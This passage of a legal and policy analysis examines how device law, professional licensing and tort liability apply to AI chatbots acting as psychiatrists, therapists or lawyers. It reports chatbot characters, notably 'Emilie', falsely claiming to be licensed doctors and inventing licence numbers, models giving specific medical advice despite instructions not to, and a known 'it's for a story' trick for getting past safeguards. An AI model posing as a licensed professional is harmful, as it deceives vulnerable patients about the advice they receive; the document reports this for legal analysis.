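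They would have treated "You have this disease" as a sign that software is a medical device, but not "You may have this disease", because the second wording leaves the decision to the user. This is a poor test for a chatbot. A developer could train its model to add "may" to every diagnosis without changing the medical content, and a frightened patient might not notice the difference. The test is also hard to reconcile with the MHRA's own explanation of direct diagnosis, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct when the user is a layperson.

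Their conclusion about disclaimers was more convincing. They thought that when a product's output is definite, what it does and the risks it poses should decide whether it is a device, rather than the manufacturer's stated intent or a line such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice". If the MHRA adopted that view, a general chatbot could become a device without its developer making any medical claim, which would reverse much of the 2023 position. The change might also need new legislation, since the current definition starts from the manufacturer's claims.

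### UpDoc and the value of a narrow purpose

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 (file number K253281) through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. UpDoc's manufacturer compared it with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator.

Patients can type or speak to UpDoc about their blood sugar, meals and symptoms, but the conversation does not determine the dose. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a health care provider chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the method of adjustment. The software then calculates the patient's instructions from those settings and, unless the provider specifies otherwise, can change a dose by no more than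 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not mention, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention, according to the company's summary attached to the FDA's clearance letter (FDA, 2025).

The company submitted tests of the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it without dangerous errors, but it did not run a clinical trial. The FDA also approved a plan for later changes, such as adding Spanish or a newly approved insulin, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

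UpDoc calls its product the first medical device software with a language model that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA's summary mentions voice and text interactions but not a language model. MedTech Dive, writing after August 2026, reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc's claim and MedTech Dive's report could both be fair if the language model only handles the conversation and fixed rules handle the insulin, since the FDA's review focused on the insulin.

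A manufacturer can include a language model in a medical device by giving it no part in the medical decision. This is much harder in psychiatry, where the conversation is often the treatment. A doctor can set a maximum dose of insulin, but can't set a similar limit on how an assistant answers someone who says their family would be better off without them.

### What the FDA is asking about generative AI

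On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, which it introduces in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. The public had until 19 October to respond to its 26 questions.

The FDA's concerns about medical devices built on generative AI resemble the problems that make a general model hard to regulate by purpose. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices can accept open-ended inputs, give varying outputs and perform several tasks. The agency lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use as one of the risks, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework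 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For example, a manufacturer may intend its assistant only to explain medication, but patients will ask it about other things.

The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Independence ranges from software that gives a general risk score to software that places a clinical order by itself. The FDA is also considering whether to treat software for patients as riskier than the same software for professionals.

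A chatbot can move from giving general information to advising a patient on treatment within a single conversation. A patient might first ask about the side effects of lithium and, twenty messages later, ask whether to skip tonight's dose. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA specifically raises the issue of conversations that become more directive as they go on. A manufacturer that tested only opening questions would miss this change.

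The FDA proposes a process for testing devices before sale that is similar to how doctors are trained and assessed. A device would first undergo standard tests of its clinical knowledge, safety and communication. The manufacturer would then confirm that it works in realistic conditions, for example through "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside real care without affecting it. A full clinical study would not always be necessary. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

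In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, doubts that the FDA will make that trade, because in her experience it has been reluctant to do so for other devices despite saying that it might. She also thinks the agency has skipped the basic question of how a manufacturer should define acceptable performance for a product whose outputs vary. Without that definition, it is hard to say whether a psychiatric assistant performs acceptably.

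Many medical devices that use generative AI will run on another company's model, which that company may update without asking the device's manufacturer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA would still hold the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about their model for manufacturers to cite in their applications. This could partly solve the information problem that Article 25 of the AI Act also tries to address. But a developer with little interest in medicine could decline, and filing would not mean the FDA had approved the model for any medical use.

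The paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices. Covington considers this omission critically important for many developers. For a general chatbot it is the main question, because all the proposed tests apply only to products already regulated as devices. Covington also thinks formal policy could take months or years, because key guidance came only years after the FDA's earlier discussion paper on AI devices, published in 2019.

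### The product that claims least is tested least

If UpDoc's manufacturer wanted its app to adjust insulin without a provider's settings, it would probably have to go back to the FDA. A person with diabetes can already ask a general chatbot to adjust their insulin this way, and the chatbot's developer has not had to test the answer, limit the dose or lock the conversation when a new symptom appears. These requirements don't apply to the chatbot because its developer claims less for it, even though it may do more than UpDoc.

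The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) tells makers of wellness products to check that their claims and marketing focus only on general wellness and not on specific diseases. This is sound advice for a company that sells a step counter, but a startup could also follow it by changing "treats depression" to "supports your emotional wellbeing" without changing the chatbot itself.

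Mental health products roughly fit the pattern one would expect if companies have an incentive to claim less. In its November 2025 briefing, the FDA reported that it had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none of them for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind, while tens of thousands of apps were available. Most of the commercial apps were offered as wellness products, which the FDA had never reviewed. The incentive to claim less can't be the only explanation, because many of these apps really are just diaries or breathing exercises, and showing that a treatment for depression works is difficult and expensive.

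Companies also have commercial reasons to make medical claims. UpDoc is available only on prescription, and a doctor has more reason to prescribe a product with FDA clearance than a chatbot that disclaims any medical purpose. The incentive to avoid medical claims is strongest for products that people choose for themselves, with no doctor to notice a mistake.

Delegates at the MHRA's workshop wanted manufacturers of regulated products to build in strong guardrails, but recognised that these might drive users to general models without them. They therefore said that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice. That would protect the regulated products from competition and some patients from harm, but like any blanket refusal, it would also block useful answers.

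For products just outside the boundary, they made the milder suggestion that a manufacturer could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why its product is not a device and how it prevents the product from gradually becoming one. Outsiders could at least compare the statement with the chatbot's behaviour. But the statement would be voluntary and the MHRA would not enforce it, so the companies with the weakest explanations would be the least likely to write one.

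Weissman and colleagues raise the possibility of authorising general decision support without tying it to a particular condition, or of authorising the company instead of each product. Either would suit a model that can discuss every disease, and the second resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for AI developers. But Weissman and colleagues concede that nobody knows the best way to assess something so broad, and that approving a company may not ensure its products are good. A well-managed developer could still offer a chatbot that is bad at recognising mania.

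Device law already works reasonably well for the startup that openly sells a psychiatric assistant, because the company's own advertising is evidence of the product's purpose. The vendor of the general assistant used in the clinic has made no medical claim. American officials could still consider whether the vendor knows about and encourages this use, for instance by training the clinic's staff to enter case histories. The EU's rules would give regulators much less basis for applying device law.

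The name and instructions of a shared chatbot character called "Dr Anna, psychiatrist" make its medical purpose obvious. But it is unclear who is legally responsible for its labelling when a hobbyist wrote the description and a platform displays it. If the platform recommends the character to people who search for "depression", the platform will find it harder to argue that only the hobbyist intended a medical purpose.

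When someone privately asks a general chatbot to be their psychiatrist, only the user has stated a medical purpose. That does not make the chatbot a medical device, but in the United States it might help prove that the developer intended a medical use. One of the courts that the FDA cites in the Federal Register accepted that consumers' intentions could be relevant if they helped show what the seller intended. A developer's usage records could therefore matter more than its disclaimer, particularly if they showed that the developer knew how many people came for treatment and designed the product to keep them coming back.

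## Professional licensing and chatbots that act as doctors, therapists or lawyers

Device law regulates products, but American states have long regulated medical advice by deciding who may give it. Each state licenses its own doctors, therapists and lawyers, and anyone else who does work reserved for them breaks the law, even if the advice is excellent. The purpose a maker states for its product makes no difference. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania used its licensing law to sue Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a platform where users create and share chatbot characters. One of those characters had told a state investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist.

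### How licensing works on people

To become a psychiatrist in the United States, a person must earn a medical degree, pass a national exam in several parts, and treat patients under supervision for years. The state licence covers all of medicine, so doctors don't need to pass a separate exam for each drug or disease. Lawyers usually need a law degree and must pass the bar exam and a character check. Licence holders may use a protected title and do work that the law reserves for their profession, such as prescribing drugs or representing clients in court.

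State medical boards continue to oversee doctors after licensing them. They set policies and discipline doctors who break them, as Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist* explains. A board can suspend a doctor or end their career. Boards or state attorneys general typically also pursue people who practise without a licence.

Licensing suits a general-purpose model better than device law does in one respect, because it already governs people, who are also general-purpose. A psychiatrist can write poems, repair bicycles and give tax advice, and the law reserves only a few acts for licence holders. But licensing also relies on the professional being a person who has a livelihood to lose and will be recognisably the same doctor next month. A chatbot has no livelihood, so any threat of discipline has to be aimed at a company.

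### Practising and holding out

An unlicensed person can break a licensing law by practising or by holding out. Practising means doing the reserved work, such as adjusting a neighbour's lithium dose, even without claiming a title. Holding out means presenting oneself as a licensed professional, for example by displaying a false diploma, even without seeing any patients. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act prohibits both. Under section 422.10, only a medical doctor may practise medicine and surgery, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to practise it, through a title such as "physician" or in any other way.

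Holding out, or presenting oneself as a licensed professional, is easy to detect in a chatbot because the title appears in the text. An official can also check a licence number against the register in a minute.

Practice is much harder to detect because it depends on how specific the advice is. A chatbot gives information when it explains that lithium can damage the kidneys, but it comes very close to practicing medicine when it tells a patient with a particular blood result to skip tonight's dose. No single word separates information from practice, and some answers, such as "people with your symptoms often need a blood test", fall between the two.

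Courts have had to decide when selling a legal self-help product counts as practising law. In 1967, New York's highest court allowed a non-lawyer to sell *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because a book for the general public does not advise any particular person. In 1999, a federal court in Texas ruled that selling *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked users questions and prepared documents from their answers, was unlicensed legal practice. The Texas legislature quickly exempted such software if it conspicuously stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer. In *Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court found that the owner of a bankruptcy website had practised law without a licence, partly because the site chose which legal exemptions a customer should claim.

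Within one conversation, a chatbot can move from giving general information, as the book did, to advising a person on their own case, as the bankruptcy website did. In Weissman and colleagues' tests on emergencies, older models readily gave such specific advice despite an instruction not to.

### Pennsylvania's conversation with Emilie

Since February 2026, a task force in Pennsylvania's Department of State had been looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026). One of the department's investigators opened a free Character.AI account in Harrisburg, using his government email address, and searched for "psychiatry". The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the conversation that followed.

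The search returned many characters, and the investigator chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

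Emilie also claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered in Britain as a specialist in psychiatry. The investigator then asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania. It replied that it was and that it had worked in Philadelphia for a while, and it gave a licence number, PS306189, that is not valid for a Pennsylvania medical licence.

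The state relies on section 422.10 and section 422.38, which prohibits anyone from practising medicine, or attempting to offer to practise it, without a valid licence. Section 422.38 also allows a court to stop the practice without proof of injury. The Pennsylvania Department of State asked for an order to make the company stop, and Dechert, a law firm, reports that the state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* points out that the state didn't need a new AI statute for any of this, since the Medical Practice Act is decades old.

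Although the complaint accuses the company of unlawful practice, nearly all its evidence concerns holding out, or claiming to be licensed. Emilie mentioned depression and offered an assessment, but in the conversation as the state describes it, it never made a firm diagnosis or recommended a drug. The state can therefore mostly avoid arguing about where information ends and medicine begins. But Pennsylvania's official announcement, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, also states the aim of stopping companion chatbots from "providing medical advice", and the complaint contains little to support an order that broad. If the state wins only on the false licence, Emilie could continue discussing depression with users.

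The complaint describes a single conversation, and a chatbot may answer differently the next time, but the result does not seem to be a fluke. White, a reporter for the newsroom Spotlight PA, tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. Some sites had no ready-made doctor, so White had to write a description that would produce one. A user who does that is close to making a private request, and it is harder to say whom the chatbot has misled.

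### Is a fictional psychiatrist holding out?

Character Technologies answered that users create its characters, that the characters are fictional, and that disclaimers in every chat make this clear, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

This argument has some merit. An actor who plays a surgeon on television is not holding himself out as a doctor, because the audience knows it is watching a drama. Emilie's description also cast the user as the patient. But viewers can't tell a television surgeon about their own symptoms and get a reply. The investigator asked a factual question about a real licence in a real state, and the answer was false. A user who doubted the disclaimer might well have asked Emilie directly, and Emilie would have said that it was a licensed doctor.

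The wording of section 422.10 helps the state because it does not mention whether anyone believed the claim. Read literally, though, the section would also cover a murder-mystery game with a doctor among the suspects. A court will probably ask whether a reasonable user could have taken Emilie's claim seriously. The disclaimer would then help the company's case, but the licence number would hurt it.

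### Why the state sued the platform

Emilie is an example of the third way users can reach an AI psychiatrist, through a shared character. Dechert and Duane Morris both describe the character as user-created. In its complaint, the state does not identify the creator and accuses Character Technologies of practising medicine by "allowing" the character to hold itself out as a doctor.

The state had practical reasons to sue the platform. Users had made more than 18 million characters, and a hobbyist who deleted Emilie would have left every other psychiatrist character in the search results. The platform can deal with all of them at once. It also earns money from the service, partly through a $9.99 monthly subscription. The platform had also been warned in June 2025, when consumer and privacy groups asked regulators to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio for letting "therapy bots" claim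 licences (Consumer Federation of America, *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint*, 2025).

The creator may also have done very little. Emilie's public description was seven words long, and nothing in the complaint suggests that the creator supplied the licence number. The model presumably invented it when the investigator asked. Holding out also ordinarily means claiming to be a doctor oneself, which the creator did not do.

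This division of labour could matter if the company relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A user posted Emilie's name and description, but it is much harder to describe the text that the company's own model produced during the conversation as a user's post.

Pennsylvania's argument is weakest where it treats the character's words as the company's own. The character, Emilie, is not a person and could not hold a licence, and Character Technologies never claimed to be a psychiatrist. Treating the words as the company's is reasonable when one company provides the model, runs it and hosts the character. If three different companies did these things, it would be unclear under the state's theory which of them was practising medicine.

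### A bankruptcy before any ruling

No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026, and the platform may soon have a new owner. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if nobody made a suitable bid. On 2 December, it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform, its brand and its models.

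Character.AI's bankruptcy sale covers 21 million user accounts and is due for a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Pennsylvania, 40 other states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The data may include what people told characters like Emilie. A real psychiatrist would have had to keep such conversations confidential.

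Bankruptcy does not normally prevent a state from enforcing laws that protect public health, so the licensing suit can probably continue. But an order against the old company would achieve little if a buyer were running the characters. The state might then have to add the buyer to the case or file a new one.

### Banning the title or banning the therapy

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's existing bans on false health care titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a title in its advertising or functionality. It also prohibits terms that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. A developer could therefore break the law by naming a character "Dr Anna, MD", even if the character never mentions a licence. The state's professional boards can enforce the law.

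AB 489 would fill the gap in Pennsylvania's argument because it holds the companies behind a system responsible for what the system claims to be. But, like any ban on false claims, it does not regulate the quality of the advice.

Illinois and Nevada went further in 2025. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it produces. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada's AB 406 prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, and from offering a system specifically programmed to do work that would count as such care if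 a person did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada as of November 2026. "Ban" is a loose description of at least the Illinois and Nevada laws, because they have the same gap as the AI Act and device law. Nevada's rule on programming covers only systems specifically programmed for therapy, and Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A startup that sells a psychiatric assistant clearly breaks both laws, but a general chatbot that talks someone through their panic attacks every night probably breaks neither if its provider never describes this as therapy.

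Unlike most of the other triggers, the Illinois rules cover how professionals use AI at work. A psychologist there may not paste a case history into a chatbot and adopt the treatment plan it returns without reviewing it. Oddly, the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so this limit seems not to apply to psychiatrists.

### New York's attempt to cover the advice itself

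A New York bill, S7263, would cover general chatbots too. It would prohibit a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give any substantive response, information or advice that, if given by a human, would amount to unauthorised practice of law or another listed licensed profession. A proprietor is anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a third-party developer that only licenses the underlying technology (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*).

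The startup with a psychiatric assistant would therefore be responsible, but the company that supplied its model would not. A platform that hosts user-made characters would also be a proprietor. OpenAI would be one too when somebody privately asks ChatGPT to be their psychiatrist, because it operates ChatGPT as well as developing the model. *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes the bill as imposing liability on AI developers, but this is true only of developers that also run the chatbot. Exempting the other developers makes sense if they cannot see the conversation, but it leaves the startup responsible for faults in the model that it may be unable to correct.

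According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, people could sue a proprietor for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful, even if the proprietor had told users that the chatbot is not human. Texas took the opposite approach to legal software in 1999, when it exempted software that carried a conspicuous disclaimer. The New York bill's approach is more sensible for chatbots, because someone who knows they are talking to a machine can still follow its advice about lithium.

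The bill's weakness is its vague definition of the advice it forbids. It takes the test for unauthorised practice by humans, which was never precise, and applies it to every answer a chatbot gives. Bloomberg Government's commentary *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends. Proprietors would have to guess before a case reached court, and a cautious one might block every question about medication or eviction, including those that a library book could lawfully answer.

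S7263 reached its third reading in the New York Senate on 4 March 2026, as Dechert notes, and still needed to pass both houses and receive the governor's approval. It appears not to have become law by early December. New York bills lapse at the end of each two-year session, which closes this month, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it in January.

### Robot lawyers

The best-known American case about an AI lawyer was brought under consumer protection law, not licensing law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which would draft legal documents and help people sue without hiring anyone. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, accused it of deceptive advertising. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer or employed lawyers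 to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order, issued in early 2025, bars it from claiming to perform as well as a professional without evidence.

The FTC's approach depends on whether a company's claims are true. A person who practises law without a licence breaks state law however skilled they are, but under this order DoNotPay could lawfully advertise a robot lawyer if it could prove that the robot was good enough. This approach rewards testing, which licensing law currently does not do for machines, but it does not cover a company that makes no claims.

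MillerKing, a small law firm in Illinois, sued DoNotPay, arguing that the company was competing unfairly as an unlicensed lawyer. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because MillerKing could not show that it had lost anything.

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, alleging among other things that ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, had practised law without a licence. According to the insurer, a woman who had settled a disability claim turned to ChatGPT when she began to doubt her lawyer, dismissed the lawyer, and used ChatGPT to produce many court filings to try to reopen the case. The insurer wants OpenAI to pay the cost of answering them. OpenAI has said the complaint has no merit.

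Drafting a motion for one person's dispute is much closer to practising a licensed profession than anything Emilie did. But Americans may represent themselves in court, and OpenAI can argue that this woman did so using ChatGPT only as a tool, like a word processor. Against that, a friend without a licence who chose her arguments and wrote her motions would probably be breaking the law. The complaint is also an awkward fit for licensing laws, which exist mainly to protect clients, because it comes from the woman's opponent and she had asked for the help.

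### The free-speech objection

Therapists and lawyers work largely by talking, so American licensing laws can conflict with the First Amendment. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when doing so incidentally limits speech.

The Supreme Court strengthened the objection in March 2026 with *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, on minors. The lower courts had treated the ban as a rule about conduct. The Supreme Court held that, for a counsellor who only talks with her clients, the ban restricted speech according to viewpoint and needed much stricter review. The ruling makes it harder to argue that talk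 therapy is merely conduct.

States may still be able to require therapists to hold a licence. A licensing rule applies whatever the therapist believes, whereas Colorado's rule allowed one view in the consulting room and forbade another. The federal appeals court in New York relied on a similar distinction in *Upsolve v. James* (2025). The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts. The court agreed that New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice limited their speech, but held that the ban did not single out a message, so the state only had to meet an intermediate standard of justification. In 2024, however, another federal appeals court sided with Ron Hines, a retired vet who emailed advice about animals he had not examined, against a Texas rule that required a physical examination first.

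A ban on AI therapy looks more like the rule in *Upsolve* than the one in *Chiles*, because it applies to all AI therapists regardless of what they tell the patient. A state may also be able to argue, as it could not in those cases, that a chatbot's output is not speech at all. In May 2025, a federal judge in a damages suit against Character Technologies wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech (Moen 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). The parties later settled, so the question remains open.

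Laws against false titles are the safest from a First Amendment objection, since states may prohibit misleading commercial claims. S7263 is the most exposed because it mentions "information", and a state would struggle to justify stopping a chatbot from repeating a pharmacology textbook. The state therapy laws are in between, and *Chiles* has made them more vulnerable than when Illinois and Nevada passed them.

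### The people who cannot afford a professional

Bans on AI advice do the most harm to people who have no other source of it. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For a tenant who can't get legal help, a chatbot should be compared with having no advice rather than with a good lawyer.

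Therapy can be just as scarce, and there is some evidence that a chatbot can help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that the team had trained for therapy, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list, and symptoms among depressed users fell by about half on average. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, but many patients are on one. A company that offered Therabot in Illinois as therapy, without a licensed professional conducting it, would break the law.

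Part of the reply is that people who cannot afford a professional also cannot pay one to catch the chatbot's mistakes. A richer user might have a lawyer review a chatbot's draft, while the tenant files it without a review. If the FTC was right about DoNotPay, the customers who most needed a lawyer were paying for a service nobody had checked. Clinicians on the Therabot trial's team monitored participants' messages for signs of danger, and a cheap app may not have anyone doing that.

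These replies support requiring evidence more than they support a ban. The access objection barely applies to laws such as AB 489, because removing a false licence number takes no help away from anyone. It is strongest against S7263 and the Illinois Act, neither of which would exempt a chatbot that does the job well.

### Utah's experiments with reserved acts

Utah is letting AI do some of the work reserved for licensed professionals and monitoring the results. Since 2024, a state office has been able to agree with companies to relax state rules for a limited experiment. Under one such agreement, the company Doctronic lets an AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. This is a relatively cautious use of AI, because a human has already chosen the drug.

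A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, allows an AI from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the terms. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI makes them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

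This resembles the way a junior doctor gains independence, and how much the state can learn from it depends on how many patients are reviewed. If reviewers find no serious errors among n patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. A clean record with 100 patients is compatible with serious errors in up to 3% of cases, and a clean record with 500 patients with errors in up to 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. That is probably good enough for acne creams, whose most common harm is irritated skin. If the AI were adjusting lithium, one dangerous mistake in 170 patients would be intolerable, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a serious error.

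Utah also decided against banning AI therapy. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits how they can use patients' data. It gives a supplier a defence against certain charges of unlicensed practice if the supplier files a policy that covers, among other things, how licensed therapists helped develop the chatbot and how it was tested. The same work would not earn a company any protection in Illinois. But the supplier writes the policy itself, and filing it is much easier than passing a licensing examination.

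### What a licence for a role would test

An exam alone would be a poor test for an AI psychiatrist. Language models have been passing professional exams since 2023, but *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) showed that patients may benefit little from that ability. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Three models given the cases directly identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used any other method they liked. The users left out details, and the models' replies were sometimes easy to misread. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a licensing test would have to cover that skill too.

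The FDA's idea of testing devices roughly the way doctors are trained would work better for licensing than an exam alone. The AI could start with staged conversations in which patients ramble, conceal their drinking or mention suicide only in the twentieth message. It could then treat real patients under supervision that loosens over time, as in Utah, at a pace that depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Medical boards trust doctors to recognise when a case is beyond them, but nobody should assume a chatbot can do this. The licence would therefore need limits, and one for a psychiatric role might require the chatbot to hand over anyone who seems manic or suicidal.

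Updates make chatbots harder to license. A doctor's habits change slowly, whereas xAI noticeably changed Grok in a week by editing a few lines of its system prompt. A licence that covered only the model's weights would let a company rewrite a chatbot psychiatrist's instructions the day after the test, while one that covered every word of the prompt would require the company to get permission to correct a spelling mistake. A sensible compromise would be to make the AI repeat the staged conversations after every change, and to restart the supervised period if its answers differ in ways that matter. Software can retake this kind of test overnight, but the regulator would have to keep changing the questions, or companies would end up training their models to pass.

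Discipline would also work differently. A bad doctor harms their own patients, and a board that suspends the doctor can expect colleagues to take over the work. A fault in a licensed model would affect all its patients at once, and suspending the model would leave them all without a therapist on the same day. Regulators might hesitate to do that to half a million people, particularly if most were doing well.

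A licence is also useful only if somebody checks for it. Nolla Health needs Utah's permission because a pharmacist will not dispense a prescription drug without a valid prescription. Similarly, judges will not usually let anyone but a lawyer speak for another person in court. But nobody checks for a licence before a person talks to a chatbot about depression. A company could spend years earning a licence for its AI psychiatrist, and patients could still ask an unlicensed chatbot for the same treatment.

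## How liability after harm is divided among developer, deployer and user

If an unlicensed chatbot tells a patient to stop taking lithium and the patient is hospitalized, the patient can sue. Most of the rules discussed so far apply only if someone has stated a purpose, claimed a title or trained a large enough model. Liability arises from the injury, so it can apply on all four routes, including the private request that many of those rules don't cover. A court must then decide how much of the loss should fall on the company that trained the model, the business that used it, and the person who typed the question.

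### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. A psychiatrist who copied a dose from a chatbot without checking it would have little defence.

Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, which lawyers call strict liability. A product can be defective because one unit was made wrong, the whole design is unsafe, or it lacks a warning. Claims about chatbots mostly concern design and warnings, because everyone talks to the same model.

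American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. They consider whether it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweigh its benefits, usually compared with a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used. The second test is close to negligence in practice. Whether the claim is for a defect or for carelessness, the injured person must also prove that it caused the harm, which is difficult if they were already ill.

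### When the model is in a role its developer did not choose

A manufacturer must design for the uses it can foresee as well as the ones it advertises. A chair, for example, should be able to hold someone standing on it, because people stand on chairs. A developer whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will ask it to be their psychiatrist, even if its terms prohibit this. Excluding a use in all of a system's documents may keep the system out of the AI Act's high-risk category, but it would protect the developer much less in a damages suit.

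A manufacturer must also warn people of foreseeable dangers that they would not notice themselves. In American drug cases, it can usually do this by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. The vendor of a general assistant might argue that it only had to warn a clinic that uses the assistant. The vendor cannot make that argument when a patient uses a chatbot without a clinic. Medical disclaimers had nearly disappeared from chatbots' answers by 2025, which would help a patient who claimed that nobody had warned them.

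Under the misuse defence, a manufacturer can escape liability if someone used its product in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. Foreseeable misuse usually does not excuse the manufacturer, though it may reduce the damages it pays. An AI developer could therefore have a good defence if a specialist took three weeks to jailbreak its model, but probably not if a user got past the safeguards by saying "it's for a story", because that trick is well known.

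In most American states, the maker of a sound component is not liable when another company builds a dangerous product with it, unless the component maker took a substantial part in the integration and thereby made the product defective. A developer that only sells a startup access to its model could rely on this rule if the startup's instructions caused the bad advice, but not if the model would give the same advice under almost any instructions, because then the model itself would be defective. The rule also gives developers a reason not to help with integration, since an engineer who helps the startup write a safer system prompt may expose the developer to a claim it would otherwise have avoided.

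Finally, courts can divide the blame. If a patient loses $1 million and a jury finds the patient 60% responsible for ignoring repeated advice to call a doctor, the patient would recover $400,000 in California. In Florida, someone who is more than half to blame generally recovers nothing.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

One principle of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, is that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. LawAI calls this person the "least-cost avoider" and applies the idea to false medical information from an AI model. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the deployer could have added guardrails, the platform could have labelled or filtered the answer, and the user could have checked it. LawAI expects people to disagree about which of these precautions would have cost the least. It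 suggests starting with developers and deployers for unpredictable errors such as invented facts, and with the user for deliberate misuse.

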